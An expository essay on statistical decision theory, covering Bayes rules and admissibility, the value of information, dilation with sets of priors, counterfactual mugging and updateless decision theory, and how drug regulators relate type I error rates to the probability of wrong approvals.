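We can plot each rule as a point, with its risk for bag A on the horizontal axis and its risk for bag B on the vertical axis. Randomising between two rules gives the points on the straight line between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. An admissible rule lies on the region's lower-left edge. Because the region is convex, we can draw a straight line through that rule's point with no achievable points on the line's lower-left side. The line's slope gives a ratio of weights for the two bags, and with those weights as the prior, no achievable point has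 a lower Bayes risk than the admissible rule.

So each sensible cut-off is optimal for a range of priors. With our losses, the best cut-off is two reds for priors between 0.318 and 0.718, three reds for priors between 0.079 and 0.318, and four reds for priors between 0.016 and 0.079. The randomised minimax rule is optimal only for a prior of 0.318, where the two answers are equally good after two reds.

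The theorem shows that a critic of priors who uses an admissible rule acts like someone with a prior, and Bayesians sometimes take this to mean that everyone who chooses sensibly is really a Bayesian. But the theorem doesn't determine which prior to use, since a cut-off of four reds and always saying "B" are both admissible.

We also can't work out what people believe from the rule they use, because the prior and the losses affect the choice only in combination. A cut-off of four reds suits someone with our losses and a prior of 0.05, but it also suits someone with a prior of 0.1 whose loss from missing bag A is 2 instead of 5.

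The converse, that every Bayes rule is admissible, holds when there are finitely many models and the prior gives each of them a positive probability (*Bayes with No Shame*, 2026). It can fail if a model has a prior of zero. Suppose the bag is either B or one in which every ball is red, and someone is certain that it is all red. Answering "all red" even after drawing a white ball is then a Bayes rule, because that person gives a white ball a probability of zero. But changing the answer after a white ball to "B" produces a rule that dominates it.

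With infinitely many models, even the original theorem needs strong assumptions. Without them, some admissible rules are not Bayes rules for any ordinary prior, as Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) explain in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*. One such rule is to report a thermometer's reading as the estimate of the temperature, when the loss is the squared error. Under any ordinary prior, the Bayes estimate would differ from at least some readings. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) describes how Wald handled such cases by including limits of Bayes rules. Duanmu and colleagues instead extend the number system with *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes, among the ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every model at least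 an infinitesimal probability.

### When the chances are known

A casino that trusts its roulette wheel doesn't need to infer anything about it. A European wheel has 37 pockets, so a gambler who bets £1 on a single number wins £35 with probability 1/37 and loses £1 with probability 36/37. The average loss is 1/37 of a pound, or about 2.7p. Over a million such bets, the casino can expect to make about £27,000, with a standard deviation of about £5,800.

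These are forward calculations, and no record of past spins would change them. The casino needs backward reasoning only if it starts to doubt the wheel, for example because one number keeps coming up. It must then consider at least two models, a fair wheel and a biased one, and needs a prior for how often wheels are biased.

Insurance is similar but usually harder, because the insurer has to estimate the chances from records. Unless there are enough records to make the posterior very narrow, the insurer should average over the chances that remain plausible.

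### Acting on one case

When we have to act on a particular observation, we first need the posterior. Then we have to predict what would happen under each action we could take.

In the earlier example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a patient who tests positive on a test with a 5% false-positive rate has about a 2% chance of being sick. Suppose the disease kills half of the sick people who go untreated. Treatment always cures it, but kills one in 200 of the people who take it, sick or healthy. A patient who has tested positive then has about a 1% risk of death without treatment (0.02 × 0.5) and a 0.5% risk with it, so the patient should take the treatment despite having about a 98% chance of being healthy.

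If the disease affected only one person in 10,000, a patient with the same positive result would have a 0.2% chance of being sick. The risk of death would be 0.1% without treatment and still 0.5% with it, so the patient should refuse treatment. A rule based only on the test's false-positive rate would lead to the same decision for both patients.

The same reasoning applies if we have to bet on the next ball instead of naming the bag. We then need the predictive probability of another red, which is 0.534 after four reds, so a £1 bet on red at even money has an expected profit of about 7p.

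### What an action will cause and what caused an outcome

Predicting what would happen under each action requires more care than ordinary prediction, because a pattern that helps predict events in a system left alone may mislead about what happens when someone changes it. Manski recounts how the economist Trygve Haavelmo, in 1943, compared two kinds of model-builder: an astronomer, who predicts events without being able to interfere with them, and a planner, who wants to know what will happen if someone changes the system.

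*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) separates four questions about Juanita, a 55-year-old woman, and the cholesterol drug Lipitor. If she has started taking the drug, is she likely to develop diabetes? If she has diabetes, did she take the drug? If she is thinking of taking it, should she? And if she took it and has diabetes, did the drug cause it?

The first two questions are about forward and backward probabilities. We can answer the second with Bayes' theorem, using a prior for whether Juanita took the drug, or we can take a sample of similar people with diabetes and count how many had taken it.

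For the third question, Juanita has to compare her chance of diabetes if she takes the drug with her chance if she doesn't. Comparing the rates among people who chose to take it and people who didn't could mislead her, because these groups may differ in other ways. Suppose the drug has no effect on diabetes, and half of the population has a 20% chance of developing it while the other half has a 5% chance. If 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group take the drug, 17% of users will develop diabetes, compared with 8% of non-users. Knowing that someone takes the drug would help us predict diabetes, but Juanita wouldn't lower her own risk by refusing it.

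Statisticians call this *confounding*. A randomised experiment avoids it by assigning the drug at random. Without one, we need assumptions about how people came to take the drug, and we generally can't test all of them.

The fourth question concerns the cause of something that has already happened. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013) use a simpler example in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*. In a large randomised trial, 30% of people with a headache recover within half an hour if they take aspirin, and 12% recover if they don't. Ann has a headache and is similar to the people in the trial. If recovery is all she cares about, she should take the aspirin, since that raises her chance from 12% to 30%.

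Now suppose that Ann took the aspirin, her headache went away, and we want to know whether the aspirin cured her. We already know that she took it and that she recovered, so there is no hidden event to infer with Bayes' theorem. We don't know whether she would have recovered without it.

The trial can only narrow the probability that aspirin cured Ann to between 0.6 and 1. Out of 100 people like her, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. If all 12 are among the 30, aspirin makes the difference for the other 18, and the probability that it cured Ann is 18/30, or 0.6. If none of the 12 are among the 30, because aspirin would somehow keep their headaches going, it makes the difference for all 30, and the probability is 1.

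In general, the lower limit is 1 − (recovery rate without treatment / recovery rate with treatment), or zero if that is negative. Even unlimited data may leave a range of answers, as in Delatte's example of individual treatment effects.

If we had heard only that Ann's headache went away, we could still ask whether she took aspirin. With a prior of 1/2, the odds that she did are 30 to 12, which is a probability of 0.71. Laplace called such results probabilities of causes, but as Dawid and Musio observe, Ann could have taken the aspirin and recovered for some other reason. So the answer we take from the trial depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin would compare 30% with 12%, someone guessing whether Ann took it would use 0.71, and someone asking whether it cured her could only put the probability between 0.6 and 1.

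Courts often need an answer to the last kind of question. In 2014, more than 3,000 women sued the drug company Pfizer in the United States, claiming that Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court accepted that the highest dose might cause diabetes, but found that the women in the two test cases had not shown that Lipitor caused their own.

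In civil cases, claimants usually have to show that their account is more probable than not. If exposure more than doubles the risk, the lower limit on the probability of causation is above 0.5, which may be enough. If exposure less than doubles the risk, that probability could still be above 0.5. With rates of 20% with exposure and 12% without, for example, it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. Dawid and colleagues warn against concluding in such cases that the probability is below 0.5.

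The question a court asks may itself depend on policy. When American states sued tobacco companies for the extra cost of health care, the companies could have argued that smokers die younger and so cost less. According to Dawid and colleagues, courts have usually not allowed this defence. The courts instead compare the real world with an imaginary one in which people smoke less and are healthier but live exactly as long as they actually did.

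### What are five draws worth?

Before an experiment, there is no posterior to use, so even a Bayesian has to average over the possible results when deciding which data to collect.

Without any draws, we would always say "B", with an average loss of 0.5. With five draws and the best rule, the average loss is 0.228, so the draws reduce it by 0.272. All of this reduction comes from the 23% of cases in which at least three balls are red, because otherwise we say "B", as we would without the draws.

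We can use the same calculation to choose how many draws to make. Suppose each draw costs 0.03:

| Number of draws | Average loss with the best rule | Value of the draws | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.336 | 0.164 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.302 | 0.198 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.131 |
| 5 | 0.228 | 0.272 | 0.122 |
| 6 | 0.191 | 0.309 | 0.129 |

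Four draws are best, because a fifth reduces the average loss by only 0.021, less than it costs. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) treats research design as a decision of this kind. A researcher planning a randomised trial chooses how many people to include and what share of them to treat, knowing how the eventual recommendation will depend on the data.

If information is free and we will use it well, getting it never lowers the expected value of our decision. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view, the probability that a horse will win given only its jockey's name is just as correct as the probability given everything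 we know about the race. Ayer's puzzle was why we should prefer to bet using the second probability.

Good's answer was that we should expect to make better decisions. In terms of losses, let f(a, x) be what action a contributes to the average loss through result x:

f(a, x) = Σ_θ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × L(θ, a)

Without the information, we have to choose one action for every result, so the best we can do is to minimise the total over all results. With it, we can choose the best action for each result separately. Since we are still free to choose the same action every time, we can't do worse:

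Σₓ minₐ f(a, x) ≤ minₐ Σₓ f(a, x)

The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the result. So free information has positive value whenever it might show that our original choice was a mistake.

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) describes the same fact in terms of posteriors. Before the draws, we know that the posterior for bag A will be one of six values between 0.002 and 0.885, and that these average to the prior of 0.1. For a posterior p, the lowest expected loss is the smaller of 5p and 1 − p. Plotted against p, this loss has the shape of a tent with its peak at 1/6. The average height of several points on the tent can't exceed the tent's height at their average p, so the draws can't raise our expected loss.

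Others had found versions of the result before Good. The Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published one in 1931. In one of her examples, a card drawn at random from a full pack lies face down, and has a 3/13 chance of being a face card (a jack, queen or king). If we then notice a mark on its back, and know that only a fifth of the marked cards are face cards, the chance becomes 1/5. Hosiasson showed that someone making a series of bets should expect to gain at least as much by using such details as by ignoring them. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, had proved a similar result in a note published decades later, and Savage proved it independently in 1954.

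A walk in the Lake District, an example from Huntley and Troffaes, shows how information can be worthless. We can take a waterproof or leave it, and can first buy a newspaper, which costs 1, to see the forecast. If it rains, the walk is worth 10 with the waterproof and 5 without it. If it stays dry, the walk is worth 15 with the waterproof and 20 without it.

Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time. If the chance of rain is 50%, taking the waterproof and leaving it at home are each worth 12.5 on average without a forecast. Following the forecast raises the average to 14, so the newspaper is worth buying. But if the chance of rain is only 10%, a forecast of rain raises that chance to just 31%. We would still leave the waterproof at home, so the forecast is worth nothing.

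Good's theorem is about expected losses, so free information can still leave us worse off in a particular case. Without the draws we would say "B". If the bag is B, that answer is right, and using the draws makes us wrong 16% of the time. We still use them because, weighted by our prior, the loss they prevent when the bag is A exceeds the loss they add when it is B.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's assumptions, including that our actions do not affect which state of the world is true. That assumption often fails in games, where other people respond to what we do. The information also has to be completely free. If someone will bet with us only while neither side has looked in the bag, we lose the chance to bet by looking.

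### Rules for people with different priors

Now suppose that many people will rely on the same rule for naming bags. Some draw their bags from shelves with mostly type A and others from shelves with mostly type B, and nobody will accept anyone else's prior. A cut-off of three reds is best for the shelf of ten, but its average loss is 0.489 for someone whose bags are split equally between the types, compared with 0.313 for a cut-off of two.

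The group can still agree on the forward probabilities. With a cut-off of four reds, the 3.1% limit on false alarms holds for every shelf. The rule may not suit every user's costs, but everyone can check the limit before the draws without discussing their beliefs.

Recht (2025), in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, thinks statistical tests are mainly useful as rules that people agree on before seeing the data, which Recht calls *ex ante policy*. Such rules constrain people who have an interest in the result, such as drug companies that want approval, engineers who want to release their features and academics who want to publish. For a randomised trial with n patients, the rule might be to recommend a treatment if the correlation between receiving it and recovering is at least 2/√n, which is 0.1 for 400 patients. If the treatment has no effect, chance typically produces a correlation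 of about 1/√n, or 0.05 here, so a result above the threshold would be unusual. Recht admits that the exact threshold is a convention.

Such a rule also seems fair because everyone knows it in advance and nobody can change it after seeing who benefits. Recht considers drawing conclusions after seeing the data complex and subjective by comparison. The contrast is less sharp when people agree on a prior. As Recht notes, a medical authority can fix a Bayesian rule in advance from the prevalence of a disease, the accuracy of a test and the harm from each kind of mistake. Under that rule, each patient gets the treatment a doctor would choose from the posterior using the same figures, as the exchange of sums above shows.

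Different priors also affect how researchers should design an experiment. A Bayesian experimenter working alone could choose which patients to treat so that the two groups match on everything the experimenter thinks important, but a sceptic might object that the groups differ in some other way. *Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments with the Gram-Schmidt Walk Design* (2019) describes work on an experimenter who has to convince an audience with many different priors, including hostile ones. That experimenter has a reason to assign at least some of the treatments at random, even if the groups are then less closely matched.

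Guarding against every sceptic can go too far, however. *Learning What to Learn* (2025) considers researchers who will combine an experiment with existing observational data, for an audience that disagrees about how biased those data are. If the researchers minimised the worst result over all priors, the design would depend entirely on the most sceptical reader. The paper instead compares each design with the best one for researchers who knew how much bias the audience suspected, and looks for a design that stays proportionally close to that best one whatever the suspected bias.

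Researchers can also help readers with different priors by reporting the data as well as the test result. "We rejected bag B at the 5% level" could mean four reds or five, but readers who know the count can each calculate a posterior from their own prior.

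## When does a plan made in advance differ from updating along the way?

In the bag problem, choosing a whole rule before the draws led to the same answers as waiting for the draws and using the posterior. That agreement depends on three assumptions. First, we start from a single prior and update it with Bayes' theorem. Second, we judge plans and actions by their expected loss. Third, the loss depends only on the true state and the action we take, so a plan affects the loss only through the action it leads to.

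People whose later choices match their earlier plans are *dynamically consistent*. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on the online forum LessWrong defines agents as dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit to a decision early, they would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one they would make at the time. Impatience is a familiar cause. Someone may find $100 in one week as attractive as $200 in two weeks, yet clearly prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Here only the person's preferences change, but later choices can also differ from plans when people want the same things throughout.

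A plan made in advance can differ from updating even with one prior, if we don't choose by minimizing expected loss. Suppose the bag comes from the shelf of ten and we accept at most a 5% risk of wrongly saying "A". Before the draws, we can plan to say "A" after four or five reds, because the probability that the bag is B and produces that many reds is only 2.8%. But if we apply the same limit after the draws, we can never say "A", because the risk is 41.5% after exactly four reds and 11.5% after five.

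### A ticket on a fair coin

Now suppose we have no single prior. Coin X is fair. Coin Y lands independently of X, but we know nothing about its chance of heads, y, which could be anything from 0 to 1. We can buy a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if X lands heads. We judge each option by its worst expected result over all values of y, much as the minimax criterion does. The ticket has an expected gain of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 whatever y is, so we should buy it.

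Before we pay, someone tosses both coins and tells us only whether they match. They match if both land heads, with probability 0.5y, or both land tails, with probability 0.5(1 − y), which adds up to 0.5. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(X heads | match) = 0.5y / 0.5 = y

P(X heads | differ) = 0.5(1 − y) / 0.5 = 1 − y

Since y could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that X landed heads could now also be anything from 0 to 1, whichever answer we hear. In the worst case it is 0 and the ticket loses 0.4, so we refuse to buy. We can foresee this before the toss, so as worst-case reasoners we would pay up to 0.1 to avoid learning whether the coins match.

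Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out in 1993 which sets of probabilities are prone to it. Good and others had proved, for a single prior, that free information is worth having. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with this result.

Dilation is less absurd than it looks. A match between X and Y is good evidence that X landed heads if Y lands heads 90% of the time, but good evidence that X landed tails if Y lands heads only 10% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains a similar puzzle this way. Someone who can't rule out either bias has learned something relevant to X without knowing whether it favors heads or tails.

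### When does the opponent choose?

It is still odd to refuse a ticket after either answer when we wanted it before. We can see what has gone wrong by comparing the expected gains from four plans:

| Plan | Y always lands tails | Y is fair | Y always lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy whatever we hear | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Buy only if the coins match | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Buy only if they differ | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
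| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first plan has the best worst case. But after a match we refuse because Y might always land tails, and after a mismatch we refuse because Y might always land heads. No single bias would make both refusals right.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the conflict by imagining a bookie who wants us to lose. In one game, the bookie has to choose the bias of Y before anyone knows whether the coins match, and our best strategy is to buy the ticket whatever we hear. In the other game, the bookie learns whether the coins match when we do, and only then chooses the bias that sets the odds for X. Our best strategy in this second game is to refuse the ticket. We and the bookie both gain information, but the bookie can make better use of it. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency, because each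 strategy is right for its own game both before and after we learn whether the coins match.

They also prove that worst-case updating agrees with the best advance plan if the set of probabilities is *rectangular*, a condition they take from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. A rectangular set contains every combination we can make by taking the probabilities of what we might hear from one member and the probabilities after each answer from any member, possibly a different one for each answer. Our set isn't rectangular, because one member makes X certain to be tails after a match and another makes X certain to be tails after a mismatch, but none does both. If we added one that did, we would refuse the ticket from the start, and planning and updating would agree. But the added member would make X certain to be tails, and we know that X is fair.

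Nobody changes the bias of Y after we hear the answer, so the first game describes our situation better, and in that game we should buy the ticket.

### Responses to dilation

One response is therefore to keep to the plan and ignore the answer. Grünwald and Halpern give another reason to do this, based on *calibration*, the requirement that stated probabilities match long-run frequencies. If we update, we always end up saying that the probability of heads is somewhere between 0 and 1, yet across all the times we say this, X lands heads half the time. If we ignore the answer and keep saying 1/2, we are calibrated and far more precise.

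It is hard to justify paying to avoid evidence that you could ignore for free. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the problem with ten black and ten white marbles, divided between two urns in unknown proportions, ten to each urn. A coin toss selects an urn, and a bet on drawing a black marble from it wins 3 or loses 1. The bet is worth 1 on average to someone who doesn't know which urn was selected. Worst-case reasoners would turn the bet down if they knew, so they would pay any amount below 1 not to find out. They cannot just resolve to ignore the evidence, because they expect to reconsider once they have it.

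Bradley and Steele keep the usual updating but replace the worst-case criterion with a more permissive one, which allows any option unless another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. After we hear that the coins match, we may buy the ticket or refuse it. Bradley and Steele prove that this criterion never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits doing so.

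Another response to dilation is to update differently. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as one motive for studying rules that can narrow a range of probabilities where ordinary conditioning widens it. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds layers of confidence about which probabilities to trust. The top layer effectively avoids dilation, though this result relies partly on a conjecture. Bradley and Steele do not think dilation is a good reason to abandon ordinary conditioning.

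The remaining response is to reject sets of priors. If we had a single prior for the bias of Y, with a mean of 0.8, the probability that X landed heads would be 0.8 after a match and 0.2 after a mismatch. We would buy the ticket only after a match, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Hearing the answer would then be worth 0.1 instead of costing 0.1.

Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation counts against sets of priors because it violates *reflection*, the principle that our present opinions should match the opinions we expect to have later. If we know that we will soon give X a probability anywhere from 0 to 1, we should apparently do so now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two possible future opinions only look alike, because a member of the set that gives heads 0.8 after a match gives it 0.2 after a mismatch. These average to 0.5, so every member satisfies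 the principle. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) also shows that people with sets of priors can defer to their better-informed selves, even though Good's theorem fails for them.

Sets of priors have other drawbacks. Adam Elga, another philosopher, considered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, but a person who considers the bets one at a time may refuse each of them. Elga at first argued that no decision rule for sets of priors could forbid refusing both, then conceded that one kind of rule does.

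A very wide set of priors can also make learning impossible. If the prior for bag A could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the posterior after four reds, because multiplying the odds by 12.7 still leaves every value possible. A prior range of 0.1 to 0.9 would become 0.585 to 0.991. So a set of priors is useful only if we can exclude some values near the extremes, which requires some of the judgment that people hoped to avoid by not naming a single prior.

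### When the plan itself changes the outcome

The last assumption was that a plan affects the result only through the action we take. This fails whenever other people respond to what they think we would do. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to beat up Bob if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off. But if Bob can tell that she would do it anyway, he may never steal, and she will never have to carry out the threat.

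Nesov (2009) devised a purer case in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that is completely honest and can predict our decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks us for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives us $10,000, but only if it predicts that we would have paid on tails. Omega appears, explains all this, and tells us the coin landed tails. We will never meet Omega again. Should we pay?

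Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse has an expected value of $0. After tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The best plan is therefore to pay, but the best choice after updating on tails is to refuse, even though both calculations use the same prior and consider only expected gain.

The proof that planning in advance and updating along the way agree relied on choosing the best action for each observation separately. We can't do that here, because what we receive on heads depends on whether we plan to pay on tails. Updating on tails removes the heads case from the calculation, and the only benefit of paying comes from that case.

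Planning to pay can be better even if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose its predictions are right with probability r, whichever plan we make. Then a plan to pay is worth −$50 + $5,000r and a plan to refuse is worth $5,000(1 − r), so planning to pay is better whenever r is above 0.505.

One reader of Nesov's post suggested a more realistic version. A neighbour spends $100 on our behalf on one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, picks the losing one, and asks for the money back. Most of us would probably pay, but we would have a friendship to protect, which is missing from Nesov's version. Also unlike in Nesov's version, the neighbour's willingness to hand over a prize didn't depend on predicting that we would cover a loss.

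### Updateless decision theory

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a theory, later called *updateless decision theory*, that recommends paying. An agent who follows it uses the prior to choose a *policy*, or decision rule, and then takes the action the policy gives for the actual observation. Dai framed the problem as deciding what an AI program should output for each input it might receive.

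McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version as a formula. The expected utility of a policy f is:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows policy f. The agent finds the best policy once, without using any observation, and then looks up each action in it. For Omega's offer, paying on tails has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero, so the agent pays.

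Choosing a policy in advance is much like choosing a decision rule by its Bayes risk, as in Wald's theory, except that a policy can affect which history occurs through someone's prediction of it as well as through the actions it leads to.

Dai's original version still used the prior but chose each action separately, so an agent could fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows us the result, and lets us take $10 or $20. We get nothing if our choice differs from the one we would have made had the coin landed the other way. An agent who expects to take $10 on heads may also take $10 on tails. Comparing whole policies avoids this, because taking $20 on both heads and tails is the best of the four possible policies.

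An "updateless" agent can still respond to what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, a program states the probability of red. The lower the probability it gave to the colour that appears, the more points it loses. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 4/9 after one red and 3/8 after two. Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities. Since each score depends only on the prediction the program makes at that point, the policy and the updated choice agree, as they do for the bags.

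### The case for updating

Defenders of updating can accept that $4,950 is the right figure before the toss and still deny that it gives us a reason to pay after tails. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni relies on the philosopher Brian Hedden's *time-slice rationality*, the view that a person before the toss and the same person after it are separate decision-makers with different evidence, and each should do what is best given the evidence they have at the time. Paying is the best policy only from the point of view of someone who doesn't know how the coin landed. DiGiovanni argues that insisting we still choose from that point of view assumes what updateless decision theory has to prove.

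But agents who pay do better on average, so it seems strange to call those who refuse rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes this inference in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of a related theory. Suppose there are two open boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million only if a reliable predictor foresaw that we would take that box alone. Schwarz thinks we should take both, because taking both gets us $1,000 more whatever we see in them. People who take only the second box usually leave with far more money, but in his view the predictor is rewarding them for being irrational.

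The intuition that we should pay is stronger when we have already received the benefit. Suppose a driver finds us stranded in the desert and will take us to the city only if he predicts that we will pay him $1,000 when we get there. Once we have arrived, we gain nothing by paying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that in the desert we would gladly rig a bomb to blow off an arm if we failed to pay, and asks why we shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a variation in which our mother meets us in the city and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She wanted us to survive as much as we did, but burning the money now would not help.

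Unlike the traveller in the city, someone who pays Omega after tails has received nothing and never will. The argument for paying therefore depends entirely on giving weight to an outcome we know did not happen.

### Which prior should we judge the policy from?

Even if we should choose by a prior, we still have to decide which one. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the probability of meeting No-mega is p and that of meeting Omega is 1 − p, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

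| Point from which we judge | Value of the policy of paying | Value of the policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting either, with equal chances | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| After meeting Omega, before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
| After tails | −$100 | $0 |

We can recommend paying here only if we update on having met Omega and then stop just before updating on how the coin landed. Some readers replied that No-mega is irrelevant because we know from the problem that Omega has appeared. Another objected that this reply uses the kind of updating the theory forbids. A defender can still argue that a sensible prior makes Omega much more likely than No-mega, but then the recommendation depends on how likely we think various imaginary beings are.

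Sometimes there is no earlier point of view to return to. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. The digit was never random, and someone who has calculated it has to imagine not knowing a mathematical fact. According to LessWrong, a full version of updateless decision theory needs a theory of probabilities for such facts, which nobody has properly worked out. DiGiovanni similarly objects to applications in which the earlier self who would have wanted to bind us never existed.

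### What binding commitments change

Nesov mentions a contract, signed before the toss, that would require us to pay a third party $1,000 if we ever refused Omega's request. After tails, we would lose $100 by paying Omega and $1,000 by refusing, so even someone who updates would pay. The contract changes the later choice so that the plan and the updated decision agree again. Similarly, the worst-case reasoner could order the ticket on coin X before anyone reveals whether the coins match.

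When we get the chance to commit matters too. *Causal decision theory* judges an action by what it would bring about, while *evidential decision theory* judges it by what we should expect given that we take it. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning us and running a simulation. LessWrong works out what each theory would recommend:

| When we can commit | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
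|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before we learn the result of the toss | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After we learn it was tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Once the scan is over, our decision can no longer affect the simulation, so causal decision theory sees no benefit in committing. Evidential decision theory does, as long as our decision is still good evidence of what the simulation did. (All three may recommend paying in the last row if we think we might ourselves be the simulation.)

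Intending to pay is a much weaker commitment than signing a contract. DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate the power of their intentions and give up money without having gained anything, because they could have changed their minds. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts that paying looks irrational at the time, but treats it as loyalty to a past self who would have wanted to commit. That may describe how some people keep promises, but it helps with Omega only if Omega can tell that we are that kind of person.

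A computer program can be held to a plan more firmly, since its designers can choose its policy before any coin is tossed. They could accept everything DiGiovanni argues and still write a program that pays. But a program that can rewrite itself may not keep the policy they gave it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own way of making decisions, including under several versions of updateless decision theory.

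How well a binding policy works depends on the prior used to choose it. Someone who promised to pay Omega and then discovered that most such beings are No-megas would want to break the promise. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto describes a related problem for agents who interact. If they commit early based on different priors, they can commit to incompatible demands. They could avoid this by learning about each other first, but only if they were willing to change their policies in response.

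## How do drug regulators use both?

Drug regulators also have to commit to a decision rule before they see the result. Before a large trial begins, the company testing a drug usually agrees with the regulator on a *success criterion*, a rule for which results will count as evidence that the drug works. Regulators also weigh a drug's safety, but for simplicity we treat a successful trial as an approval.

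The direct probability that an ineffective drug would pass is called the *type I error rate*. In standard trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost always expects it to be at most 2.5%. Patients have more reason to care about the inverse probability of a wrong approval, which is how likely a drug that passed is to be ineffective. As with a positive medical test, this depends on a base rate, here the share of effective drugs among those that companies test.

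### From one error rate to the other

Let α be the type I error rate, s the share of effective drugs, and w the trial's *power*, the probability that an effective drug passes. The probability that a drug is ineffective and passes is (1 − s)α, and the probability that it is effective and passes is sw. Dividing the first by the total gives the probability of a wrong approval:

P(ineffective | success) = (1 − s)α / ((1 − s)α + sw)

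Suppose companies test 10,000 drugs, with a type I error rate of 2.5% and a power of 80%:

| | 70% of drugs are effective | 10% of drugs are effective |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drugs that pass | 5,600 | 800 |
| Ineffective drugs that pass | 75 | 225 |
| Share of passing drugs that are ineffective | 1.3% | 22.0% |
| Effective drugs that fail | 1,400 | 200 |
| Ineffective drugs that fail | 2,925 | 8,775 |
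| Share of failing drugs that are effective | 32.4% | 2.2% |

The trials have the same error rates in both columns, but an approved drug is about 17 times as likely to be ineffective when few drugs work. A successful trial multiplies the odds that a drug is effective by 0.8/0.025, or 32. If each drug had to pass two independent trials, the share of approved drugs that are ineffective would fall from 22.0% to 0.9%, but only 64% of the effective drugs would pass.

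Lee and Zelen (2000), in *Clinical Trials and Sample Size Considerations*, applied this reasoning to 87 trials from an American network of cancer centres, 25 of which (29%) had found a significant difference between treatments. Most of the trials had a type I error rate of 5% and a power of 80% to 90%, so this result would be expected if the treatments really differed in about 30% of the trials. On this estimate, three of the 25 positive results (12%) were false.

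The true number may be higher, because Lee and Zelen counted a trial as positive if any of its major outcomes was significant, and testing several outcomes makes a false alarm more likely. If the real false-alarm rate was 10% instead of 5%, about a quarter of the positive results would be false by the same calculation.

Lee and Zelen wanted researchers to first decide how often they could accept being wrong after a positive or a negative result, and then work out the type I error rate and power from that. They were especially worried about false positives, because repeating a positive trial may be unethical and patients could receive a useless treatment for years.

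### What "success" leaves out

The 22% applies to someone who knows only that the trial succeeded. The full results contain more information, because they also show whether the drug passed barely or easily.

Suppose again that 10% of drugs are effective, and that each effective drug has an effect just large enough to give its trial 80% power. A drug passes if its measured benefit is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the benefit is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the probability that the drug is ineffective is 65%. At three standard errors it is 9%, and at four it is 0.6%. The 22% is the average of this probability over all passing results.

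The probability of a wrong approval is a backward probability, but we can calculate it before the trial and use it to compare success criteria. After the trial, a doctor should use the posterior probability given the actual data.

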